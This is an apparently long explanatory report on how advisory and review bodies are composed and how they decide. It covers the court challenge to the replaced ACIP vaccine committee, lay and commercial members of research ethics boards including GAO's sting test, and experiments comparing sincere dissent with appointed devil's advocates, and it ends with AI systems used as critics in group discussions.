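The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over Kennedy's vaccine policy, and later added the new appointments to their case. Brian Murphy, the federal judge who heard the case, gives the fullest official account of the replacement in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Choosing a member had usually taken about two years. Officials invited nominations from medical organisations and other experts, applicants sent references and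 conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed the applications. Kennedy named the first replacements less than four months after taking office, and his department did not publish the usual call for nominations.

Murphy checked the new members against the committee's charter, which requires expertise in vaccines or immunisation. The committee had fifteen members by March 2026, and Murphy found that "even under the most generous reading," only six had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of those six had joined in late February, after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and he assumed they were qualified without examining their expertise. So of the thirteen members whose appointments the plaintiffs challenged, he accepted the expertise of only four.

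Murphy found no evidence of relevant expertise for six of the others, among them a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician. He thought another three had some arguably relevant experience, but not enough. One of these was Robert Malone, who worked on early mRNA research in the 1980s and 1990s. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy agreed that many were experts in their own fields. He added that further evidence might show more experience with vaccines, since the government had relied only on short biographies from the committee's website.

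Kennedy also changed who prepared the evidence. ACIP's working groups study the research and draft recommendations for the full committee to vote on. Representatives of outside medical organisations used to take part, but by August 2025 Kennedy had removed them, calling their organisations special interest groups.

### How the recommendations changed

The new committee soon changed several recommendations. In June 2025, it advised manufacturers to stop using the preservative thimerosal in flu vaccines. In September, it voted to replace the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with one that left the choice to patients and their doctors. The CDC had previously used that type of recommendation for only four other vaccines, each time for specific age groups with particular risks.

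The clearest reversal came in December. ACIP had long recommended a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, as Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains. The new members voted 8 to 3 to leave the decision to individual parents when the mother had tested negative for the virus. The CDC adopted this recommendation and the two earlier ones.

Kennedy's appointees did not all vote the same way, but at least three of the eight would have had to change sides to reverse the result.

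The timing makes the change of members the most likely reason for the change in advice. It is hard to believe the former committee would have abandoned the newborn dose within the same six months. But a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the new members caused the change, because Kennedy changed other things too. The members no longer heard from the same working groups, and the plaintiffs allege that some members and invited speakers made misleading claims before the votes. Hearing the same presentations might have changed the former members' votes.

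Kennedy also replaced all the members at once, so no former member voted alongside the new ones. The studies of financial ties could compare people at the same meeting. If half of the old committee had stayed, researchers could likewise have checked whether old and new members disagreed about the same evidence.

We also can't tell from the votes why the new members wanted a change. They may have known less about vaccines, or worried more about side effects and less about infections. They may also have wanted to please the person who appointed them. In the formula for required confidence, expecting to lose the seat for voting the wrong way has much the same effect as owning shares in the applicant. Canen and Iaryczower needed hundreds of meetings to separate members' knowledge from their preferences, so a handful of votes isn't enough. To judge whether the new advice was better or worse, researchers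 would need to know what happened to the patients.

Some vaccine policy changed without the committee. In May 2025, before he removed the old members, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven on the advice of three other health officials. It did not consult ACIP, even though Kennedy had by then chosen all its members. These changes suggest that official policy would have moved in the same direction even if the old members had stayed. But Murphy concluded that the CDC could not lawfully change its schedule without a recommendation from ACIP. If he is right, an official who wants a different schedule has a strong reason to control who sits on the committee.

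### What the courts have done

US law requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the work it has to do. Officials have a lot of freedom in how they meet this requirement because there are many ways to balance a committee. But on March 16, 2026, Judge Murphy ruled that the new Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) probably broke the law. In his view, a committee made up largely of non-experts could not represent the range of opinion among experts.

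The plaintiffs wanted Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government argued that he should suspend only as many members as needed to restore balance. Murphy thought that picking individuals would amount to the court choosing the committee, so he suspended all thirteen appointments, along with the committee's votes and the January cut to the childhood schedule. The suspensions last until the case is over.

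The government appealed the suspension of the members but not the other two parts of the order. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." The government also argues that the medical groups have no right to challenge the appointments in court.

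At the appeal hearing on October 6, Zorn said Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the courts might block any new appointments too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Some of the judges had doubts about Murphy's order. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained in the order why the law allowed him to block the appointees, and that it was hard to tell what harm the block was meant to address. The medical groups' lawyer said the block protected public health. The judges did not rule at the hearing.

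ACIP normally meets three times a year (Serebrov, 2026, *Uncertainty reigns as ACIP remains on court hold*), but by the date of the hearing it had not met since Murphy's ruling. It had cancelled two meetings, and a third, planned for later in October, was in doubt. ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* reports that this leaves the CDC with no working committee to recommend new vaccines or new uses for existing ones. Doctors can still prescribe a newly licensed vaccine, but insurers don't have to cover it for free without a recommendation, which nobody can currently make.

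Murphy's order did not reinstate the 17 former members. If a court suspends an official's new appointees without reinstating the old ones, the official has still ended the previous committee.

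## Outside and lay members on research ethics boards

Few officials replace a whole committee at once, as Kennedy did. A more common reform is to put one or two outsiders on a body of insiders. American research ethics boards have worked this way for decades. More than half of them belong to universities, and a university's own staff usually make up most of its board. The outsiders mainly help improve the consent forms, which tell volunteers what a study involves. It is much less clear that they change which studies go ahead.

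### What the rules require

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to include at least one member whose main concerns are scientific and one whose main concerns are not. At least one member must have no tie to the institution, directly or through immediate family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

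A board needs at least five members. To approve a study that carries more than minimal risk, a majority of them must meet, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote yes. The unaffiliated member doesn't have to attend, as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) points out. On a five-member board, three members can therefore meet and two of them can approve a study over the third's objection, and all three may work for the institution. For many low-risk studies, one experienced member can do the review alone.

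The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has ruled that one person can serve as both the outside member and the lay member, so a board could consist of four of the institution's scientists and one outsider. Klitzman suggests in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that this ruling may defeat the purpose of the rules.

World Health Organization guidance defines a lay member as someone with no biomedical training and no tie to a research institution, and recommends that committees include enough of them to influence decisions. The guidance is not binding, and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* found that the committee it studied left lay people off its panels.

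### Who the outsiders are

Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members at leading US research institutions between 2007 and 2009. They usually called the outsiders "community members" but were often unsure whom these people represented. Boards tended to find community members by word of mouth, and many were lawyers, social workers or retired professionals. One community member had run the board's office and now worked for a research company whose studies the board reviewed. At another institution, clergy on the board praised its studies in church and helped recruit volunteers, which could give them a conflict of interest.

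In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining the board of the Ochsner medical centre as a member of the public. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years and had sat on ethics boards for 25 of them. He had also worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina, and his doctor headed the board.

Someone like Butcher can follow the science, which many lay members struggle to do. But a retired scientist probably weighs the risks of research much as the other scientists do, so appointing one may not add the different view that the rule seems meant to provide.

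### What they do in meetings

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 board meetings that community members attended. Boards assign each application to particular members, led by a primary reviewer. Community members were rarely primary reviewers and were hesitant to take that role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in those roles but were more likely to raise confidentiality. They played a markedly greater role in discussing applications not assigned to them, where they concentrated on what the consent form disclosed. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members gave a non-scientist's view more than the community's.

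Assignments matter because most members say little without one. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at eight of the 25 US medical centres with the most NIH funding, and found that chairs and primary reviewers did most of the talking. They suggest that smaller boards might work equally well, but a member who seldom speaks may still be the one who notices a serious problem. A board that wants to hear from its outsiders could make them primary reviewers more often, as one of the boards in Klitzman's study did.

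In a small earlier survey that Klitzman cites, 88% of 32 lay and unaffiliated members had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their board, and 78% wanted more education. Yet these members had served for more than eight years on average, and most had advanced degrees.

Lay members may also lack confidence because nobody has told them what they are there to contribute. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covered 38 studies from around the world. Most lay members concentrated on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists for everything else. In one of the studies, the non-scientists on ethics boards thought of themselves as people without expertise, unlike members of community advisory boards, who advise researchers on behalf of a particular community and considered themselves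 experts on it.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes another study by Lidz's team, of 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. Boards consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. So outsiders contribute most to consent forms, which already get the most attention from boards. A clear form protects people by helping them refuse a study they don't like, but it is a weak safeguard if the study is too dangerous to offer to anyone.

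There is some evidence that outsiders affect decisions. One chair told Klitzman that the board gave extra weight to community members' opinions when deciding whether to postpone an application, and that it postponed applications with unclear consent forms. Postponement leads to delays and rewriting, but not necessarily to refusal. Recordings show who spoke, but not what the board would have decided without the outsider. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence on which mix of members makes a board most effective.

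### Conflicts among the insiders

An outsider might be most useful when the other members have something to gain. GAO cites a survey of academic board members, published in 2015. Of those who reported conflicts, 20% did not always disclose them to the board, 32% did not always leave the room for the discussion, and 25% voted on a study in which they had a conflict, which the rules forbid. In a similar survey from 2005, 45% had not always disclosed their conflicts, so disclosure had improved. Because members were reporting their own lapses, the true figures may be higher.

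Unlike members of FDA's drug committees, ethics board members often decide for themselves whether to step aside over a conflict of interest, according to the same interviews (Klitzman, 2011, *Members of the Same Club*). One of the 11 boards GAO examined said it checked its doctors against the public register of payments from drug and device companies.

Board members may also have conflicts of interest that don't involve money, such as wanting to help a colleague whose study is under review or hold back a rival. The institution may want the study for the income and prestige, and federal rules don't require boards to manage that kind of conflict. An unaffiliated member is less subject to these pressures but has only one vote.

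### One study, three boards

Boards can disagree about the same study. Nicholls and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, counted 61 papers on variation between boards. Several studies found that boards interpreted and applied the same guidelines differently.

GAO ran a small test of this, which its head of special investigations described to Congress (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Investigators made up a company and its product, a device to help women heal after surgery. They gave the company's researcher a fake CV and medical licence, and wrote a vague plan for testing the device on people. The device matched several of FDA's published examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the plan to three commercial boards, chosen partly because they asked for less paperwork at the start.

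One board approved the study unanimously after asking for little more than a simpler consent form. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe." The investigators had told the board that FDA had already cleared the device for sale, but nobody checked FDA's online database, which listed no such clearance. The board also did not ask for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

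Another board did ask for those results, and an employee later called the plan "junk." The third board voted unanimously to reject the plan, which one member called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." None of the three questioned the fake CV or licence.

GAO's test shows that one board's approval, even a unanimous one, can be weak evidence that a study is safe. It does not show how often bad studies get through, because GAO tested only three boards and did not choose them at random. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* identifies the approving board as Coast IRB, which soon closed and had to find other boards for about 300 active trials.

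### When the applicant pays and chooses

Companies that run drug trials can often choose which board reviews them, and many hire a commercial one. In the published debate *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), the bioethicists Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliot argue that this gives the whole board a conflict of interest, because its income comes from companies that want approval and can go to another board if it is too strict. In the formula for required confidence, the hope of future business lowers the threshold for approval, just as a member's shares in the applicant would.

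An applicant's freedom to choose a board matters even if no board changes its standards to win business. Suppose each board has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, independently of the others. An applicant who can try five boards has a 1 − 0.9⁵ chance of getting at least one approval, or about 41%. If each board also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good study, the chance that two boards both refuse it is 1%. Shopping around therefore reduces false rejections but increases false approvals. In practice, boards' errors are probably not independent, which makes repeated attempts less useful. But an applicant may know which board is the most lenient and go there first.

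Lemmens and Elliot also describe boards that were very close to the applicant. Citing *Bloomberg Markets*, they report that a board owned by the wife of a vice president at the trial company SFBC International approved some of the company's trials. They also cite the magazine's report that Western Institutional Review Board, a large commercial board, once reversed a decision under pressure from a trial's sponsor, using a panel dominated by substitute members.

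In a similar scandal in Switzerland, the authorities learned in 1999 that a company in Basel was recruiting asylum seekers and people from Eastern Europe for drug trials. Some of the consent forms were in languages the volunteers did not understand. The lead researcher ran the company and was also the local director of the commercial board that had approved the research.

Basel responded by requiring boards to get official approval and giving them exclusive jurisdiction, so applicants could no longer choose their board. It approved no commercial boards, and the Swiss Supreme Court upheld the new rules. The American membership rule, by contrast, specifies who must sit on a board but does not stop an applicant from looking for a friendlier one.

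BioWorld reports that Congress asked for GAO's test partly to learn whether researchers were choosing boards for speed and price. GAO's investigators also set up a fake board, whose office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The government put the board on its official register without checking that it was real.

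### The case for commercial boards

Ezekiel Emanuel, the bioethicist on the other side of the 2006 debate, replied that university boards have conflicts of interest too. Their members judge their own colleagues' work, often see reviewing as an unpaid chore, and belong to institutions that want the research. He accused Lemmens and Elliot of relying on three anecdotes and giving no data on the quality of the main commercial boards.

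Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, explain how their for-profit board in Canada tries to protect its members' judgment. The owners and managers have no vote. The members are outside experts who earn a fee for their time whatever they decide and have no share in the profits. Its meetings always have more than the minimum of five people, and members of for-profit boards often also serve on university boards. These rules weaken the link between a member's pay and vote, but the company still has an interest in keeping its clients, and it could presumably stop hiring strict members.

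Commercial boards are faster. In GAO's sample, two of them took about three weeks from application to final approval, compared with about 18 weeks for two boards at research institutions. The sample is tiny, but experts gave GAO plausible reasons for the difference. Commercial boards meet more often, pay their members and have more staff, while university boards may also spend time trying to improve a study's design. A quick review can therefore still be careful, although most of the experts worried that a focus on profit or speed could make boards backed by private equity less attentive to possible harms.

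Commercial boards also have more experience reviewing a trial for all its sites at once, which the government has required since 2020 for much of the research it funds at more than one institution. Using a single board removes disagreement between local boards, but that board's mistakes can affect every site.

Partly for these reasons, the share of drug research that went to boards unconnected with any research institution rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure. GAO calls these boards independent. Some may be non-profit, but two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did 92% of the independent boards' drug reviews in 2021. Applicants therefore have fewer boards to choose from than they once did, but a client dissatisfied with one of the two large companies could still turn to the other.

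Emanuel acknowledged in 2006 that nobody had directly compared the quality of commercial and university boards. He instead cited regulators' records showing one FDA warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at non-profit institutions. This difference is weak evidence unless we know how many boards of each kind there were. Even in 2021, independent boards made up only 2% of the total. Emanuel also wrote that federal regulators had asked Western Institutional Review Board to re-review studies at universities in trouble. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, checked this with the head of the office concerned, who said the office had never done so.

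GAO's analysis of FDA inspections from 2010 to 2021 is more useful because it gives rates. Inspectors found violations serious enough for official action in 7% of inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all inspections. This is slightly unfavourable to commercial boards, but FDA inspected few of them. In its letters after inspections, FDA most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures, which may have little to do with whether a board made good decisions.

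Outsiders also find it hard to see how commercial boards work. *Flying Blind* reports asking several prominent for-profit boards for their review materials and getting a response from only one.

### Whether boards protect anyone

Regulators check whether boards follow the rules, but GAO found that neither of the two federal agencies responsible had assessed how well boards protect volunteers, although official bodies had been recommending such assessments since 1998. Researchers have also mostly measured things other than protection. In the review by Nicholls and colleagues, the largest group of papers (53%) examined boards' structures and procedures.

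Researchers, sponsors and hospitals also protect volunteers, so a safe trial doesn't prove that the board did its job. A bad outcome can be hard to interpret too. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 US sites compared lower and higher oxygen levels for premature babies, both within professional guidelines. Babies on the lower level were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more likely to die. Regulators later found that the board at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out these risks. The board had failed the parents, who needed to know the risks before they agreed. But the trial led paediatricians to recommend higher oxygen levels, which may have saved other babies.

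A more practical test would be to send boards mock studies with known flaws and see whether the boards notice the flaws, much as GAO did in 2009. Researchers could also use mock studies to compare boards with and without outsiders, or commercial boards with university ones. This would measure the boards' judgment rather than how much harm they prevent, and boards might behave differently if they knew a study was fake.

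In 2023, GAO recommended that the health department bring people together to examine mock studies and other ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate. The department consulted experts in 2023 and 2024. GAO then closed the recommendation, although the department had not adopted any new measure.

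## Genuine dissent and appointed critics

People often put outsiders on a review body hoping they will disagree with the insiders, but lay members of ethics boards tend to defer to the scientists. Experiments on small groups suggest that a body makes much worse decisions when nobody disagrees. In some, even a dissenter with the wrong answer helped the others find the right one. Appointing a critic usually works better than having no criticism, but not as well as having a member who sincerely disagrees.

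### When everyone starts on the same side

Group polarization is the tendency of people who lean the same way to lean further that way after talking to each other. Suppose nine members of a review body each go into a meeting thinking a product is 75% likely to be safe. Most of the reasons they have to share are reasons to think it safe, and each member finds that the others agree. They might well leave the meeting thinking it is 90% likely to be safe. A member who needs 85% confidence to approve would have voted no before the meeting and yes after it, without seeing any new test results.

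Members are sometimes right to become more confident when they find that they agree. Suppose two members both started at even odds and reached 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, on entirely separate evidence. Together they have odds of 9 to 1, so they should both be 90% confident. But if they reached 75% by reading the same briefing paper, they should stay there, because neither has evidence the other lacks. Polarization does harm when members who all relied on the same material count each other's agreement as extra evidence.

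Mixed groups seem less prone to this. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites earlier studies in which groups that disagreed at the start polarized less, were less overconfident and were less likely to underestimate risks.

American judges show a similar pattern in much higher-stakes decisions. Federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three, and judges are assigned largely at random, so researchers can compare how judges vote with different colleagues. In their 2006 book *Are Judges Political?*, Cass Sunstein and colleagues sorted judges by the party of the president who appointed them. In many areas of law, including sex discrimination and environmental regulation, judges voted most predictably along party lines when all three came from the same party. A judge who sat with two from the other party tended to vote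 more like them. The effect did not appear in abortion and death penalty cases, perhaps because judges already had firm views on those issues.

A judge outnumbered two to one can't win the vote but can still influence the majority. The legal scholars Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller suggested in 1998 that this judge acts as a potential whistleblower, who can publish a dissent exposing the majority if it ignores precedent to get the result it wants. A member of a review body who can't publish anything has less influence over the majority.

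### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also go wrong because its members never put together what they know. A hidden profile is a problem whose right answer appears only when members pool facts that each of them alone has. In an AI release review, for example, one person might know that a safeguard often fails on very long documents, and another that most customers will use the model for them, but neither fact would worry anyone much by itself.

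Schulz-Hardt and colleagues built such a problem for students in Munich. Groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten good or bad points. The researchers gave all three members the bad points of the best candidate, C, but divided most of C's good points among them. For the other candidates, they did the reverse.

| Candidate | What each member saw | What the three members knew together |
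|---|---|---|
| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| A, B or D | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

In a pretest, 62 of the 71 students who saw all the information chose C, compared with 9 of the 83 who saw only one member's share of it.

Discussion often fails to bring together facts that are divided among a group's members. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided. Groups often compare preferences and settle on a favourite before they have gone through the facts. When they do discuss the facts, one that three people know is more likely to come up than one that a single person knows, because any of the three can mention it. Members also prefer to bring up facts that support their own choice. When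 someone mentions a fact nobody else had, the others tend to find it less credible because they can't confirm it.

In the Munich experiment, the students studied their information and wrote down which pilot they preferred. The researchers used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't. Each group had to reach a unanimous choice. The results below cover 135 groups.

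| Members at the start | Groups that chose the right pilot |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Surprisingly, the 12 groups in the second row chose a pilot whom none of their members had wanted. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One of the groups that agreed stopped when its members found they had the same favourite, without exchanging any facts.

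Longer discussion probably doesn't fully explain the result, because groups in other experiments exchanged more facts without deciding any better. In Munich, groups whose members disagreed also repeated a less one-sided set of facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think a group needs both longer and more balanced discussion.

A single dissenter helped a group of three about as much as a three-way split did. Groups with one dissenter against two chose correctly in 20 of 46 cases, and groups in which all three disagreed did so in 18 of 42. This is encouraging for a review body that can find only one critic, but it may not hold for a larger committee, such as one of nine, where a dissenter may face eight people instead of two.

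Dissent helped much more when the dissenter favoured C, the right choice. Groups with one supporter of C chose C 62% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random from their members' three favourites. These supporters had no more information than anyone else, but they liked C despite C's mixed record, and so kept the group talking about C until the other good points came out.

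The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is less certain. If one fewer of those 46 groups had found the right pilot, the difference from the groups that agreed would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with the students' existing preferences.

Stasser and Titus had looked for a benefit from disagreement and found none. In their experiment, 12% of the groups meant to disagree chose the best option, compared with 24% of the groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two explanations. First, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions. Second, the intended disagreement was between two pairs, which may work differently from one person holding out. If the second explanation is right, it limits how far the Munich result applies to committees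 that split into camps, as they sometimes do.

A later attempt to repeat the result gave weak support. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, gave a modified version of the pilot task to 30 groups of three people who already knew each other. Before the task, some groups did a jigsaw puzzle that taught them either to look for facts only one member had or to be ready to drop their first choice. Disagreement had no clear effect on decisions across all the groups, and it helped the untrained groups only by a lenient statistical test. That comparison had only five groups on each side, so it could easily have missed a real effect or shown a false one by chance.

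Klocke also found that disagreement made people more partisan in what they said but less biased in how they weighed what they heard. His participants probably held firmer opinions than those in Munich, because he had given each of them facts that favoured a particular pilot. People with firm opinions argue for their own choice, but if every option has an advocate, the group still hears the case for each. The training made groups share more facts without improving their decisions, so telling reviewers to keep an open mind may be a poor substitute for including a critic.

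### Pretending to disagree

Some review bodies have no critic. A critic may be a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against the favoured option regardless of their own beliefs, or an authentic dissenter, who holds the minority view.

The management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments on devil's advocates in a 1990 meta-analysis. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it as evidence that the technique improves group decisions, and they conclude the same about dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* specifies that groups using either technique did better than groups that relied on expert advice without any conflict. These experiments don't show whether a devil's advocate is as good as a real dissenter.

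Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that appointed critics work as well as genuine dissenters. *Improving decision making by means of dissent* (Nemeth, 2001) compared the two in an experiment that she later described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They could choose one of eight amounts, from almost nothing to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that everyone would choose a low amount.

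The messages on each participant's screen came from a script. Two of the other three people always appeared to agree with the participant. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments, word for word.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own, instead of repeating the case material or other people's comments, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

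An assigned critic can harden the majority's view because members collect more reasons to think they were right as they answer each objection. They then feel they have dealt with the other side. They have little cause to wonder whether the critic is right, since the critic may not believe the objections either. Nemeth adds that members have less reason to engage seriously with someone who is playing a part, because they can't talk that person out of it.

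Participants who faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for their own side than those who faced a sincere dissenter, but the experiment doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissenter at all. Nemeth also counted thoughts, and having more thoughts in favour of a low award doesn't make that award wrong.

Her next experiment tested whether a better kind of devil's advocate would be effective. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had groups of four discuss a management problem over eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same prepared comments in every version with a dissenter. In one version, the others thought the accomplice sincerely disagreed. In the other three, they knew the accomplice was playing devil's advocate. In one of these, they didn't know what the accomplice really thought. In another, they knew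 the accomplice privately agreed with the majority, and in the third, they knew the accomplice privately believed the arguments. The participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could.

Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, not even the one everybody knew believed the position they were arguing. Asking people to play a role seems to have been enough to remove the benefit, even when they agreed with the role.

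The "sincere" dissenter in Nemeth's experiments was an accomplice too, so the others' beliefs about that person were what mattered. The script made the arguments equal, which probably gave the devil's advocate a better chance than it would have in a real meeting. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and so make weaker or more superficial objections. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* points out that devil's advocates also have little to gain by pressing hard.

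### When the role still helps

Nemeth's participants worked mostly alone at a screen and had no correct answer to find. Devil's advocates were more helpful in experiments with real discussions, though genuine disagreement still helped more.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were split, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. This seems to be largely because people become less sure of themselves when a colleague sincerely disagrees, which gives them a reason to look at evidence against their view.

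When members of a review body already disagree, a devil's advocate may help bring out that disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two options over a series of decisions. Groups that disagreed at the start and also used a devil's advocate showed less escalation of commitment, which is the tendency to keep or increase investment in a losing course of action. A review body can face a similar problem when it has already approved earlier versions of a product and the developer has spent heavily on the next one.

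This seems to conflict with Nemeth's second experiment, in which giving a known dissenter the role removed the benefit. Perhaps the role gave the real minority in these groups permission to keep arguing through several decisions, whereas Nemeth's accomplice was following a script and would have kept arguing anyway. The two experiments also measured different things, so they don't settle how a review body should treat a member who already disagrees.

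Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups that talked freely. The devil's advocate groups also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder for a team to carry out its decision together. The researchers recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and warn that it may help less when the right answer is better hidden.

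Taken together, the experiments suggest that genuine dissent works better than a devil's advocate, and that a devil's advocate works better than unchallenged agreement. The difference between genuine dissent and a devil's advocate is clearest in how widely people think and what information they look for. It is less clear in whether they reach the right decision.

### From the Vatican to red teams

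The original devil's advocate was a Catholic Church official called the promoter of the faith. From 1587, he had to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by questioning the candidate's miracles. Most of the people deciding, including the Pope, were likely to favour the candidate. The process could take decades, so the promoter had far more time than a committee member who gets ten minutes at the end of a meeting.

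The Church abolished this adversarial role in 1983, when it streamlined the process. The title survives, but its holder now chairs the theologians who discuss a candidate. When the Church considered Mother Teresa, it heard evidence from a sincere opponent, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led to better scrutiny, but nobody can tell whether it did. The case does show that when a genuine critic has no vote, the people in charge can hear him out and carry on.

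Red teams make the contest more serious, and in Nemeth's description they compete to defeat one another. She objects that such exercises often still lack authenticity because people are playing a part. AI developers also use "red team" for people who test whether they can get a model to do something dangerous. These teams may avoid the problem Nemeth found because they can present a demonstration instead of an argument. If a tester gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon, the tester's private opinion of the model's safety makes no difference. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested red teams of this kind.

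A review body can also ask for a written opposing case. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people who have made a decision spend several days writing pages on why it is wrong, and then answer questions about what they wrote. She considers this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter. For an AI model, this would mean writing the strongest argument that the model is not safe enough, to consider alongside the developer's safety case. The idea is plausible because someone who spends days looking for faults may find some and start to believe in them, but it is Nemeth's advice and not a result from her experiments.

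Some organisations do much less. At major meetings of the Singaporean bank DBS, according to Time, a slide appears at random moments with a cartoon raccoon and a question such as "What could go wrong?" This gives doubters an opening and takes almost no effort. But a slide can't follow up on what people say, and it doesn't help if nobody present has any doubts.

### AI systems as critics

An AI system can argue against a group without risking a career or friendships. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this with 48 people in South Korea, in 12 groups that each had three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers told the seniors they could decide whether the junior deserved extra pay. In an online chat, the groups discussed which employee to promote and which contractor to choose. The researchers gave the junior different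 background information from the seniors so the junior would tend to disagree.

Each group made one decision by itself and the other with an AI critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About every eight messages, the system summarised the emerging opinion and posted a counterargument, often as a question. Another part of the system checked that the counterarguments weren't repetitive.

In questionnaires, people reported being more satisfied with both the discussion and the decision when the AI took part. Satisfaction rose most among the juniors, who also reported feeling safer to speak. Participants rated the discussion as slightly more mentally demanding with the AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups made better decisions with the AI.

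*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged groups that were predicting risks and, under certain conditions, improved their decisions. But researchers could check the answers to these tasks, which is seldom possible for a decision about whether to release an AI model.

Developers can also design an AI critic to look for facts that the group has missed. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs its system to identify the job applicant the group currently favours, pick a rival and give strong reasons for choosing that person, using only real facts about the applicants. It may not matter that such a critic has no opinion if it gets a member to mention something nobody else knew. The critic would then be more useful for hidden profiles than for persuading a majority that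 they have weighed the risks badly.

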